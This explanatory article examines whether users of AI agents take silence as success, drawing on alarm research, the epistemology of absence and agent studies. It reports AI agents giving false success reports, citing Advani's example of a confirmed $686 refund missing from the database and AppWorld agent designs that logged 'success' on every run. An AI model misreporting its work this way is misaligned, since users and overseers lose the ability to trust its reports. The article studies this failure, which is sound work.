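# Whether users of AI agents take silence to mean success, and the risk of silent failure

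## What does silence from an automated system mean, and when is it evidence of success?

An AI agent is a language-model system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, to carry out a task in several steps with little or no human input between them. The work can take minutes or hours, so the user usually does something else in the meantime and later has to judge whether it went well from the messages that did or did not arrive. Engineers faced the same problem with alarms, autopilots and scheduled programs long before language models existed. Most research on how people interpret silence from a machine comes from those older systems, and the few direct experiments on AI agents date mostly from 2026.

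The owner of a small online shop might have an agent process the day's returns at two o'clock every night and ask to hear only about problems. The agent reads the requests, issues refunds through a payment provider and updates the stock list. If she finds no message one morning, her inbox looks the same whether all the refunds went out, the payment provider rejected half of them and the agent didn't mention it, the computer restarted at midnight and the job never began, or the agent sent a warning that the mail filter moved to the spam folder.

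### Silence, silent failure and false success

Silence is the absence of any message meant to get the user's attention, during the work or after it. A failure is silent if no usable sign of it reaches the person who depends on the work. If the agent writes the rejected refunds to a log file that the shop owner never opens, the failure is silent for her. A visible failure produces a sign that the user sees, such as an error message or a failed test. The same failure can be visible to a technician who reads the logs and silent to everybody else.

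Computer engineers use "silent failure" in a narrower sense than the one above. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) defines a service failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and classifies failures partly by whether the user gets a signal. A failure is "signaled" if a mechanism inside the system detects it and sends a warning, and "unsignaled" otherwise. The mechanism can also raise a false alarm or miss a real failure. In a "silent failure", the system stops delivering any service at all, as when a computer in a network stops sending messages. The silent failures that matter to users of AI agents are mostly unsignaled failures in this vocabulary, and the agent may produce plenty of output while they happen.

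An agent's output can include a confident closing message even when the task has failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined recorded runs of agents on simulated customer-service jobs and everyday app tasks. In one example, an airline agent's last message confirms an updated reservation and a refund of $686, but the airline's database has no record of it. Advani calls this false success, meaning that the agent says the task is done when it is not.

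A "done" message can be a form of silence, since it requires no response from the user and can omit the failure she needs to know about. In *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, Klieber (2024) distinguishes literal silence in human conversation, where nobody says anything, from silence by omission, where somebody speaks but leaves a particular matter out. Klieber thinks the two call for different treatment, and with agents they also have different effects. A shop owner who hears nothing may wonder whether the task was done, whereas a confirmation gives her a reason to stop wondering. As Advani points out, a crash, a refusal or a hand-over to a human leaves the case visibly open. After a false report of success, the customer believes that the problem is fixed, and the refund doesn't go out until somebody notices the damage.

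### Two conventions

Engineers have built some systems to stay silent when all is well and others to send a message, so whether an empty inbox is reassuring depends on which kind of system it is.

Under one of them, silence means success. The best-known example is Unix, a family of operating systems whose command-line tools print nothing when they succeed. A command that copies a file, for instance, ends without a message. *Philosophy*, the first chapter of Eric Raymond's *The Art of Unix Programming*, calls this the Rule of Silence: "When a program has nothing surprising to say, it should say nothing." According to a passage of the book that Linuxtopia reproduces, the habit dates from 1969, when terminals printed so slowly that every unnecessary line wasted the user's time. Raymond thinks it is worth keeping on faster machines because one program's output is often another's input, and because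 unnecessary output can hide important information. LINFO's *The Rule of Silence* gives a reason closer to the shop owner's: the user's attention is valuable, and a well-behaved program should not waste it.

The Rule of Repair comes directly after the Rule of Silence in Raymond's list, and under it a program that must fail should "fail noisily and as soon as possible". The Rule of Silence depends on the Rule of Repair, because a tool that prints nothing whether it succeeds or fails technically follows the Rule of Silence but leaves its user with no way to know which happened.

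Aircraft designers follow the same convention in what they call the dark cockpit. In training slides for a flight-safety seminar, Airbus (2017) says that no white lights means the system is set and the aircraft is fit to fly. Before this design, according to the management magazine Planet Lean, crews spent much of their capacity checking normal conditions, some aircraft carried a flight engineer to monitor the systems, and finding an anomaly among all the readings could take a long time.

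Pilots can rely on a dark panel because the aircraft is engineered to alert them to problems. The Airbus slides require the automation to indicate when it cannot do what the crew has asked, and to give a caution before or when it disconnects. According to the slides, however, the aircraft suppresses some alerts during particular phases of flight. In those phases, a dark panel is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, at least for the conditions that the suppressed alerts cover.

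Under the opposite convention, silence means a breakdown. Avižienis and colleagues describe systems that engineers design to fail only in specified ways. One type is the "fail-silent" system, whose failures, to an acceptable extent, consist of going quiet rather than "babbling," which is sending erratic output that other components might take for real data. A missing message from a fail-silent component can indicate failure, but only if a healthy component sends something at known times. Engineers use a heartbeat for this, a regular signal that shows a system is still running, so that its absence reveals a breakdown.

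Silence from a Unix command is a sign of success, but silence from a fail-silent component is a sign of failure. The shop owner asked to hear only about problems, so she follows the Unix convention. If she had asked for a summary every morning, the same empty inbox would be a sign of failure.

Users of commercial agents have no shared convention to rely on, because agents differ in how much they report while working. In *What Are You Doing?*, a study of in-car assistants, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) note that the coding tool Cursor works almost silently until it finishes, the agent Manus narrates its work step by step, and the search assistant Perplexity previews its steps but withholds partial results. Intermediate feedback is what an agent tells the user about its plans and partial results while it is still working. When a user gets no feedback at all, the researchers use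 the phrase "ambiguous silence", which they take from earlier research on speech interfaces.

### How much a silent run tells the user

Three quantities settle how far silence should reassure anyone. Let *s* be the chance that the job succeeds, *a* the chance that a failure produces a notice, and *f* the chance that a success produces a false alarm. Silence can come about in two ways. Either the job succeeds and no false alarm sounds, which has probability *s*(1 − *f*), or the job fails and no notice goes out, which has probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*). Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the first by the sum of both:

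P(success | silence) = s(1 − f) / [s(1 − f) + (1 − s)(1 − a)]

The result is the negative predictive value of silence: the share of silent periods or silent runs in which nothing was in fact wrong.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of nights and never raises a false alarm. Over 1,000 nights, it succeeds on 900 and fails on 100. If it reports 80% of its failures, 20 failures are silent, so 900 of the 920 silent nights (97.8%) are successes. If it reports only 20%, the figure is 900 of 980 (91.8%). If it never reports failures, every night is silent and the figure is 90%, the same as the overall success rate, so the owner learns nothing from silence. The table shows the same calculation for a better and a worse agent, again without false alarms.

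| Chance of success (s) | 80% of failures give notice (a = 0.8) | 20% give notice (a = 0.2) | None give notice (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.90 | 0.978 | 0.918 | 0.900 |
| 0.50 | 0.833 | 0.556 | 0.500 |

Equivalently, silence multiplies the odds of success by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *a*). With *a* = 0.8 and no false alarms, the factor is 5, so odds of 9 to 1 become 45 to 1. When *a* equals *f*, the factor is 1 and silence carries no information, and when *f* is larger than *a*, silence is evidence of failure. For silence to mean success 999 times in 1,000, an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and raises no false alarms would have to report about 99.1% of its failures.

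The top right cell of the table shows that an agent that never reports a failure but succeeds 99% of the time has a negative predictive value of 0.99, higher than the 0.978 of the weaker agent that reports most of its failures. The 0.99 is just the agent's success rate, because the agent is silent whether it succeeds or fails. If the agent then gets harder work and its success rate falls to 50%, it will have succeeded only half the times it is silent, but the owner will see no difference in their inbox.

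Small risks also add up over many silent nights. If each silent night has a 97.8% chance of being a success, independently of the others, there is about a 48% chance that thirty in a row include at least one failure.

The same formula covers the opposite convention. Suppose the agent sends a "done" message after 95% of its successes and, wrongly, after 30% of its failures, and never sends anything else. Silence now means the absence of that message, so 0.95 replaces *f* and 0.30 replaces *a*. Of the 900 good nights, 45 pass without a message, as do 70 of the 100 bad nights. Only 45 of the 115 silent nights, or 39%, are successes. The "done" message is right in 855 of 885 cases, or 96.6%. That is better than the overall success rate of 90%, but about one confirmation in thirty is false.

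The extreme case appears in records of actual agents. AppWorld, one of the two benchmarks that Advani used, sets tasks in simulated email, calendar, payment and shopping apps. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and separate tests check whether the apps are in the right state. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they completed a run, whatever the tests found. For completed runs under these designs, *a* is zero, because the status shows only that the agent stopped normally, not whether it did the task. Advani therefore left both designs out of his count of false successes. He also set aside 3,120 runs with no status, because those agents had stopped in the middle of the task. In these records, a missing status was clear evidence of a breakdown.

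### Acting on silence

Research on alarms distinguishes reliance, which is carrying on without checking because no alarm has sounded, from compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it does sound. A system can justify one without justifying much of the other. If the shop owner's agent has a false-alarm rate of 5% and still reports 80% of its failures, then in 1,000 nights it raises 80 genuine alarms and 45 false ones. Only 64% of its alarms are genuine, but 97.7% of its silent nights are successes. Users might well grow tired of this agent's alarms and still be sensible to trust its silence.

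How much checking is sensible depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. At a negative predictive value of 97.8%, a silent morning has a 2.2% chance of hiding a failure. If a hidden failure would take ten hours to repair, the expected loss is 13 minutes a morning, so a five-minute check that reliably finds the trouble is worth doing. If the repair would take two hours, the expected loss is under three minutes, and the owner can reasonably skip the check. But if the agent never reports its failures, the chance of a hidden failure is 10%, which raises the expected loss on the two-hour repair to 12 minutes and makes the check worthwhile.

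Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate and the stakes warrant. Skipping a check can be reasonable, so a skipped check alone doesn't show that a user was complacent.

These choices depend on trust. Kirmayr and colleagues adopt Lee and See's widely used definition of trust as "an attitude that an agent will achieve an individual's goal" under uncertainty and vulnerability. ("Agent" here covers people and machines of any kind.) People can trust a system more or less than its record justifies, so researchers have to measure the trust people feel separately from the trust the record justifies. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability.

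Silence makes calibration difficult because a user who repeatedly finds that silent jobs went well learns only that *s* is high. She learns almost nothing about *a*, which concerns what happens when a job fails. An agent that succeeds on 99% of nights has about a 60% chance of getting through fifty nights without a failure. If it does, its user has no experience of how it behaves when something goes wrong, and she might easily assume that it would report a failure.

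### The conditions for reading silence as success

Everyone reasons from missing news, and often correctly. Logic textbooks have long warned against a similar inference, the argument from ignorance, which concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) examines when reasoning from missing news is legitimate. Its title gives the key premise, which Goldberg calls the truth-to-testimony conditional: if some event had happened, the person would have heard of it. Because she has not heard of it, she concludes that it has not happened. Whether her reasoning is sound depends on whether the premise is true in the case at hand.

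The assumption that one would have heard can easily be false. In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg recalls telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over two decades. The friend denied it, saying he would have heard. But the news had seldom covered the subject, so the fact that he hadn't heard was no evidence. By contrast, Goldberg notes, anyone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower collapsed can be confident that it still stands.

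*Spreading the Credit* (Palermos, 2015) lists five conditions that, in Goldberg's account, are together enough for a belief based on the absence of a report to count as knowledge. There must be a source that tends to report on the kind of matter in question. The source must reliably find out the truth and publish it. It must have had enough time to do so. No report can have come. And the person must be in a position where she would have received a report if there had been one.

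Goldberg had in mind sources that investigate and communicate, such as newspapers and neighbours. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, reword the conditions to include sources without intentions, such as eyesight. The source must track the fact and make evidence of it available. They argue that where coverage is good enough, a person will in most cases have evidence of a fact if and only if the fact obtains, and that absence of evidence is then evidence of absence. In the formula, this "if and only if" corresponds to a high *a* and a low *f*.

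For a user to learn of an AI agent's failure, four conditions must hold: something detects the failure, the report does not depend on the part that failed, the channel to the user works, and enough time has passed. The probability that all four hold is *a*, which is the product of each condition's probability given that the earlier ones held. If each of these probabilities is 0.9, *a* is only about 0.66. If any of them is zero, *a* is zero.

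Detection is often the weakest step in error reporting. Avižienis and colleagues call an error that is present but undetected a latent error. They also note that a service can comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, who may recognise the failure only from its consequences. If the shop's agent refunds the full price of items on which the owner meant to charge a restocking fee, every payment goes through and every technical check passes. The system raises no alarm because nothing in it records that the owner wanted to charge the fee.

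Goldberg doesn't list independence of the report separately, probably because news sources are normally independent of the events they cover. *Le Monde*, for example, could still report the collapse of the Eiffel Tower. An agent, by contrast, is often both the worker and the only reporter. If its computer crashes, it can't report the crash. Less obviously, if it misreads a reply from the payment provider as a confirmation, its closing message will reflect the same mistake. Advani found that false success was far rarer in a set of tasks where a separate simulated user could check the agent's work, though he cautions that isolating the cause would take more such settings.

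Human silence can carry a different kind of information. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* models a person's silence as the result of a conflict between what the speaker wants the audience to believe and outside constraints, such as the need to be accurate. If a roofer would like to say that the roof is watertight but doesn't, the customer can take that as a hint that it may not be. This inference works only if the constraint restrains the speaker. It doesn't work for an agent that writes "success" at the end of every run, and a user who reads the agent's messages as she would a tradesperson's may see candour in a message that would be the same whether or not the run succeeded.

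Goldberg's last condition is the channel condition. In an interview, Iran Daily's *Scholars need brutally honest feedbacks to keep them honest* (2023), he gives the example of somebody in a house in Michigan's Upper Peninsula with no internet or newspapers, who can conclude nothing from having heard nothing. The shop owner is in the same position if messages go to the spam folder. A longer channel can fail at more points. Pedersen and Kallestrup note that news commonly passes from reporters in the field to global agencies and then to national ones, and that the evidence has to get through the whole chain. An agent that hands parts of its task to other agents creates the same kind of chain, since a failure that a sub-agent reports must still be included in the message that the user reads.

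As for time, Goldberg remarks in the same interview that nobody can expect the *New York Times* to know about something that happened in Chicago fifteen minutes ago. Likewise, silence at ten past two is no evidence that a job running until four has succeeded. Silence begins to be evidence of success only once the user has waited longer than the normal detection delay, which is the time between the start of a failure and a person learning of it. This delay differs between failures of the same job. A rejected payment shows up within seconds, while a refund to a closed bank account may bounce days later.

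Goldberg and Palermos disagree about what makes such reasoning reliable. Goldberg attributes part of its reliability to the community, since good institutions produce good coverage. Palermos accepts the five conditions but replies that, on Goldberg's own account, institutions only supply the background, and the belief is reliable only if the individual has matched her expectations to the coverage she actually gets. He argues that the credit for such knowledge belongs partly to the individual and partly to her community. Whichever philosopher is right, the implication for agents is fairly clear. Developers largely determine *a*, but the user has to know roughly what it is. A user who moves from an agent that reports most of its failures to one that reports none, and keeps her old expectations, will reason as she did before and wrongly treat silence as evidence of success.

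Reasoning from silence can also lead people to reject evidence that does reach them. Goldberg says in the Iran Daily interview that when somebody tells him major news that none of his newspapers has carried, he often doubts the person because of that gap. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) analyses this as a way of closing an argument with very little exchange, which can justify dismissing surprising claims. The dismissal is sound when coverage is good. But suppose a customer writes to the shop to say that her refund has not arrived, and the owner assumes the agent would have reported a failed refund. If the agent never reports failures, its silence gives the owner no reason to doubt the customer, whose complaint may be the only notice of the failure the owner will get.

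## How do people read a silent alarm or a message that never comes?

Silence from an agent that reports four out of five of its failures deserves more confidence than silence from one that reports none of them, but users may not treat the two differently. Psychologists studied how people respond to silent machines decades before AI agents existed, mostly by having students watch a simulated cockpit or control panel with the help of an alarm. Their results apply to agents only by analogy, because the participants could see the gauges and often learned within seconds whether they had judged correctly. Someone who hands a job to an agent may be away for hours and may never look at anything like a gauge.

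### Meyer's prediction

The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from Joachim Meyer. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), he had students look for signals in a simulated production plant with the help of a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to the indicator's accuracy but kept responding to invalid warnings until the end of the experiment. Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, one for its alarms (compliance) and one for its silence (reliance).

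Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), then analysed how a rational user would respond to such a system. As Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler summarise the result in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are genuine, and reliance should depend only on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences in which nothing is wrong. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast has a poor positive predictive value, but if it never misses a fire, its silence is still excellent evidence that there is no fire. On Meyer's analysis, its owner should stop rushing to respond when it sounds but continue to trust its silence.

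False alarms slightly lower the negative predictive value, the share of silent nights that were successes, because they leave fewer successful nights silent. But even if the shop agent that reports 80% of its failures also raised a false alarm after half of its successes, that share would fall only from 97.8% to 95.7%.

### False alarms and the silence between them

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred. They also watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge and pressed a key whenever its value left the permitted range. The value left that range in half of the 30-second trials.

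One group worked without help, and another had a voice alert that was always right. In a third group, the alert caught all 40 failures in the 80 scored trials but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. In the last group, the alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants in advance which kind of error to expect.

In the false-alarm group, silence always meant that nothing was wrong, so participants could have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke. To test whether they did, Dixon and colleagues measured how well people steered in the seconds before anything happened, assuming that people who are watching the gauge steer worse. The average tracking error was 243 in the false-alarm group and 182 in the miss-prone group, while the other two groups averaged 98 and 131. The difference between the false-alarm and miss-prone groups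 was not statistically significant, but the false-alarm group steered clearly worse than the group with the perfect alert. The false-alarm group also took longer to respond to a genuine alert, averaging 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.37 in the miss-prone group and 0.41 in the perfect-alert group. False alarms therefore lowered both reliance and compliance, while misses lowered only reliance.

This contradicts Meyer's prediction, but the measure is ambiguous. The false-alarm group heard the voice in 72 of 80 trials, so its members may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert, not because they distrusted the silence. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but note that the group responded more slowly once an alert came, which is odd if its members had prepared. They also suggest that so many voice alerts may be distracting in themselves, or that false alarms are so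 conspicuous and annoying that people come to see the whole system as error-prone.

The same experiment has a more encouraging result. Participants with the miss-prone alert knew that it missed most failures and could see the gauge for themselves, and they went along with it only 5% of the time when it wrongly stayed silent. The false-alarm group went along with 35% of the false alarms.

If the effect occurred only because one kind of error is easier to notice than the other, it should disappear when both are equally easy to notice. Wiczorek and colleagues created that condition in a study of 60 students, who had to decide whether a blurred picture of nine digits contained a 3. Before each picture, a red cue indicated that it did or a green cue indicated that it didn't. Participants won or lost ten points on each answer and found out immediately whether they were right. For two of the four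 groups, the green cue was correct 90% of the time. The red cue was correct 95% of the time for one of these groups and 75% for the other.

The researchers measured reliance on the green cue by how much more readily people answered "no" after seeing it than in rounds without cues. When the red cue was correct 95% of the time, people relied on the green cue. When the red cue was correct only 75% of the time, they didn't rely on the green cue at all, even though it was still correct 90% of the time. In the other two groups, where the green cue's accuracy varied instead, the researchers found no significant effect on how people responded to the red cue.

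Each group had 15 people, so finding no effect on compliance is weak evidence that there is none. The green cue was also an explicit all-clear, which makes it more like an agent's "done" message than an empty inbox. In all four groups, participants would have told the pictures apart better by simply following the cues, so they trusted the system too little rather than being complacent.

The largest of these experiments found the pattern Meyer predicted. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, had 88 participants fly a simulated aircraft while a signalling system helped them with a second task. The system was 90% or 60% reliable, and its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance.

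Chancey and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the system, and used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the errors' effect on reliance passed through trust. They found a link between false alarms and reliance after all in the group that faced high risk, where more false alarms went with a change in trust, which went with a change in reliance. In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a dissertation on the same experiment, Chancey (2016) traces this path back to participants' judgements of how well the system performed. Misses lowered reliance, but not through any of the trust ratings. People can apparently start checking an alarm that misses things without reporting less trust in it, so trust questionnaires may be a poor measure of how people respond to silence.

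### Why the experiments disagree

The results conflict partly because of what each experiment changed along with the false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task while a traffic display warned them of possible collisions. When the alert was more prone to false alarms, compliance fell but tracking improved, apparently the opposite of what Dixon and colleagues found.

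However, Wickens and Colcombe had made the alert more sensitive, which also made it miss fewer conflicts. At the first setting, it missed 10 conflicts in 80 events and raised 10 false alarms. At the more sensitive setting, it missed 4 and raised 16 false alarms. When the alert stayed silent, the event was harmless in 24 of 34 cases (71%) at the first setting and 18 of 22 (82%) at the second. Silence had become better evidence of safety, so pilots had good reason to pay more attention to their main task. Most designers of real alarms also accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, because they consider a miss worse.

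The stakes people have in mind also matter. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, gave 72 students a similar digit-spotting task, but let them give up two points for another look before answering. Half of the conditions presented the task as cancer screening with an alarm system, and the other half as sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points were the same under both descriptions, so a participant who cared only about the score had no reason to check more under one than the other.

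People using the false-alarm-prone system checked more than anyone else when the task was described as cancer screening, and less than anyone else when it was described as tissue sorting. In the cancer task, they often re-checked all-clears as well as alarms, although the system's all-clears were no less accurate than a neutral system's. The researchers urge caution because some results did not match their predictions. For instance, the description made no difference to people using the other two systems.

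The table compares the four experiments with enough detail to calculate both predictive values. The first figure in each cell is for the comparison system and the second is for the system with more false alarms.

| Experiment | Alarms that were genuine | Silences or all-clears that were correct | Reliance with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 100% → 56% | 100% → 100% | Fell |
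| Wiczorek and colleagues | 95% → 75% | 90% → 90% | Fell |
| Wickens and Colcombe | 78% → 72% | 71% → 82% | Apparently rose |
| Wiczorek and Meyer | 80% → 60% | 80% → 80% | Fell in the cancer condition only |

When a system gives more false alarms but misses fewer problems, people seem to notice that its silence has become more reliable. When its silence is only as reliable as before, extra false alarms still tend to make people rely on it less, and this effect appears to be stronger when a missed problem seems serious. The high-risk result in Chancey's data fits this pattern, but the overall result doesn't.

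A likely reason is that people dread missing a problem more than reacting needlessly, so when they doubt the system, they doubt its silence first. In the experiment with the blurred digits and optional second looks, people re-checked all-clears more often than alarms even when both were right 80% of the time. Wiczorek and colleagues also cite work by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the alarms' accuracy.

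### Complacency

In the experiments so far, people mostly trusted silence too little, but aviation researchers worried that people would trust it too much. The coding manual for NASA's incident-reporting system defines complacency partly as "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*). Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that people are more likely to make this assumption when a machine's behaviour never changes. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a mindset that people form when they first encounter a device and that strengthens each time it behaves the same way.

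In their experiment, 24 adults steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored four engine gauges. When the system detected a fault, a red light came on and the system corrected the fault itself. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press a key. The system detected either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block. For some participants, this number was the same in every block, and for the rest it alternated. The researchers told all participants that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

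During the first ten minutes, the constant and alternating groups did not differ significantly in how many of the automation's misses they caught. In every later block, the alternating group did better. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off near the end, the constant group improved but still didn't catch up. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the same pattern from two experiments with 40 participants. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, and it vanished when watching the gauges was the only task, because people then caught nearly everything. This kind of complacency therefore seems to require other work that competes for attention. Users of agents usually have such work, since doing something else is much of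 the reason to delegate.

The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Even someone who checks as often as they should will miss some failures that happen between checks. If a fault is visible for ten seconds and a person glances at the gauge every twenty, they will catch about half of the faults. Whether that is often enough depends on how common faults are, how much harm a missed fault does and what else needs attention. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often people should check and then show that they checked less often.

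The objection weakens the conclusion from the 1992 and 1993 experiments, because detecting faults is only an indirect measure of checking. But one result in the earlier report is hard to reconcile with optimal checking. Within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven faults in every block did not do significantly better than people whose automation missed two. The alternating group, whose automation missed an average of four and a half faults per block, caught a larger share of them. The people with seven misses per block had the most reason to look at the gauges, so they were probably checking too little, unless the alternating group was checking too much. Nobody can say which group was closer to the optimum, though, without agreeing on how much weight to give each missed fault and each interrupted task.

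*Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) came closer to what Moray and Inagaki had asked for by recording where people looked. In the study, 65 students did a version of the same flight simulation for three ten-minute blocks. One group had no alarm. The other four had an alarm that never sounded falsely but caught only 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 faults in each block, depending on the group. Unlike the automation in the earlier experiments, the alarm only signalled faults, and participants had to correct them. The researchers told participants that the alarm was imperfect but didn't say how reliable it was.

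People estimated fairly accurately what share of faults their alarm caught. The group whose alarm caught 69% of faults estimated 67%, and the group whose alarm caught 94% estimated 87%. During silent periods, people with the worst alarm spent a growing share of their time looking at the gauges, much like the group without an alarm. People with the two best alarms looked at the gauges less, and the amount hardly changed from block to block. The extra looking hurt performance on the steering task, where most groups improved with practice but the group with the worst alarm got slightly worse.

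All four alarm groups dealt with more faults than the group without an alarm, which caught 73%. People and alarm together caught 90.7% with the worst alarm and 95.8% with the best. If participants dealt with every fault the alarm announced, those figures imply that people with the worst alarm found about 70% of the faults it missed, while people with the best alarm found only about a third. These shares are rough, because the differences in combined performance between the four alarms were not statistically significant. Still, they show how a better alarm can make people worse at catching the faults it misses, even as fewer faults are missed overall.

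Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which the automation caught 87%, 98% or 99.7% of faults. The more reliable it was, the less well people monitored it, and their monitoring did not improve with experience over three sessions of about 100 minutes. Monitoring less closely may still be sensible when failures are rare and minor. It becomes dangerous when a rare failure is serious, because a long run without problems gives people practice at ignoring the gauges and almost none at noticing that something is wrong.

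### What senders leave out and doctors don't pass on

Unlike an alarm, a seller has a stake in what people believe, and economists have a theory about what buyers should infer when a seller says nothing. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality on a scale from 1 to 5, with each value equally likely. The seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but can't lie, and wants the buyer to think it is as high as possible. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to reveal it. Silence would then come only from sellers with a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 would reveal it too. Sellers with a 2 would then do the same. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only sellers with the worst product with nothing to gain from disclosure, so buyers should treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

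Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory. In each round, one participant saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another, who then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders revealed good numbers, as the theory predicts, but often withheld poor ones. This raised senders' earnings because many receivers guessed too high when they weren't shown the number. On average, senders correctly anticipated these high guesses. Receivers became more sceptical of silence when they got repeated feedback about the hidden numbers.

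Feedback may explain why these receivers were too trusting while the people with the blurred pictures were too suspicious. In the picture experiment, participants learned after every trial whether the cue had misled them. Without such feedback, receivers have to infer what silence means from the sender's motives, and many people don't reason that far. Users of agents often get little feedback about silent runs, so the disclosure experiment may be the better guide to how they respond. But the theory assumes a sender who knows the truth and withholds it on purpose, so it fits a company that chooses not to display its agent's error rate better than an agent whose software never detected the failure.

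Some medical practices tell patients that no news about a test is good news, so a patient who hears nothing is supposed to conclude that the result was normal. Casalino, Dunham and colleagues (2009), in *Frequency of Failure to Inform Patients of Clinically Significant Outpatient Test Results*, reviewed the records of 5,434 patients at 23 American primary-care practices. For 135 of 1,889 abnormal results, or 7.1%, they found no record that anyone had informed the patient. The rate ranged from zero at some practices to 26.2% at the worst. Staff may have told some of these patients without writing it down, so the true rate could be lower.

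For an individual patient, hearing nothing is still strong evidence of a normal result. Suppose that one test in ten is abnormal and that a practice contacts patients only about abnormal results. At the average failure rate of 7.1%, about 99.2% of the patients who hear nothing have normal results. At the worst practice's rate of 26%, about 97.2% do. Patients can't easily tell these practices apart, because most patients at either one hear nothing and nothing bad follows. But a patient whose result is abnormal has a 7% chance of not being told at the average practice and a 26% chance at the worst, and the advice that no news is good news removes the reason to call and ask.

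### When silence reassures and when it worries

People may also check their phones more when the phones are silent. *Sound of silence* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) compared how often people used their phones under different notification settings. Those who had silenced their phones checked them more often, especially if they scored high on fear of missing out, a worry that others are having experiences or exchanging news without them. People who silence their phones may differ in other ways from those who leave the sound on, so the comparison alone can't show that muting caused the checking.

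In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned people to different notification settings. People who received their notifications in three batches a day felt better than people who received them as usual. People who received none gained little and reported more anxiety and more fear of missing out. Batching notifications and turning them off both removed most interruptions, but people with batches knew when the next news would arrive.

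The owner of a smoke alarm expects a sound only if there is a fire, so silence supports the belief that all is well. Someone who mutes a phone knows that messages will arrive without a sound, so silence is no evidence that none have come. In the formula for P(success | silence), muting makes *a* zero, and the owner can find out what has happened only by looking. Checking more often is then reasonable, although fear of missing out can lead people to check far more than the messages warrant.

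By analogy, an agent's silence should reassure users most when they think the agent would have reported any trouble, its past silent runs seem to have gone well, and they are busy with something else. Silence should worry them when they were expecting a message, when a failure would be serious, or when frequent false alarms have made them doubt the agent in general. Few of these conditions depend on how often the agent actually reports its failures. Because most of an agent's work succeeds, a user may relax even if it never reports a failure, and because another agent sends too many false alarms, the user may keep checking on it even if it reports nearly all of its failures.

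## Does working quietly build or erode trust in an AI agent?

The alarm experiments varied how accurate a machine's warnings were. Developers of AI agents also have to decide how much an agent should tell its user while it works, even when there is nothing to warn about. Kirmayr and colleagues ran the most direct test of that choice, giving 45 people an in-car voice assistant in two versions, one that stayed silent until it finished and one that described its progress as it worked.

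### The in-car experiment

Participants sat in a mock-up of a car, with a tablet as the centre display, and read out requests that took the assistant several steps. In the longer of the two tasks, the assistant had to find a Mr Bergheim's address in an email, plan a route there and add a charging stop if the battery would fall below 10%.

Both versions acknowledged the request with a click and an on-screen note that planning had begun. The silent version then gave no updates until its full answer. The talkative version gave an update every five seconds, aloud and on the screen. For example, it announced that it had found Lukas Bergheim in the contacts, then that an email from him contained the address. It ended with a shorter summary. The researchers timed both versions to finish together, after 26 seconds in the shorter task and 45 in the longer one. Every participant did both tasks with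 both versions, once with nothing else to do and once while using mouse clicks to keep a simulated car in its lane.

The talkative version did better on all four ratings. The table gives each difference as Cohen's *d*, which is measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Rating | Effect of updates (*d*) | t(44) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed | 1.01 | 7.67 | < 0.001 |
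| User experience | 0.54 | 3.30 | 0.002 |
| Trust | 0.38 | 2.10 | 0.042 |
| Task load | −0.26 | −2.19 | 0.034 |

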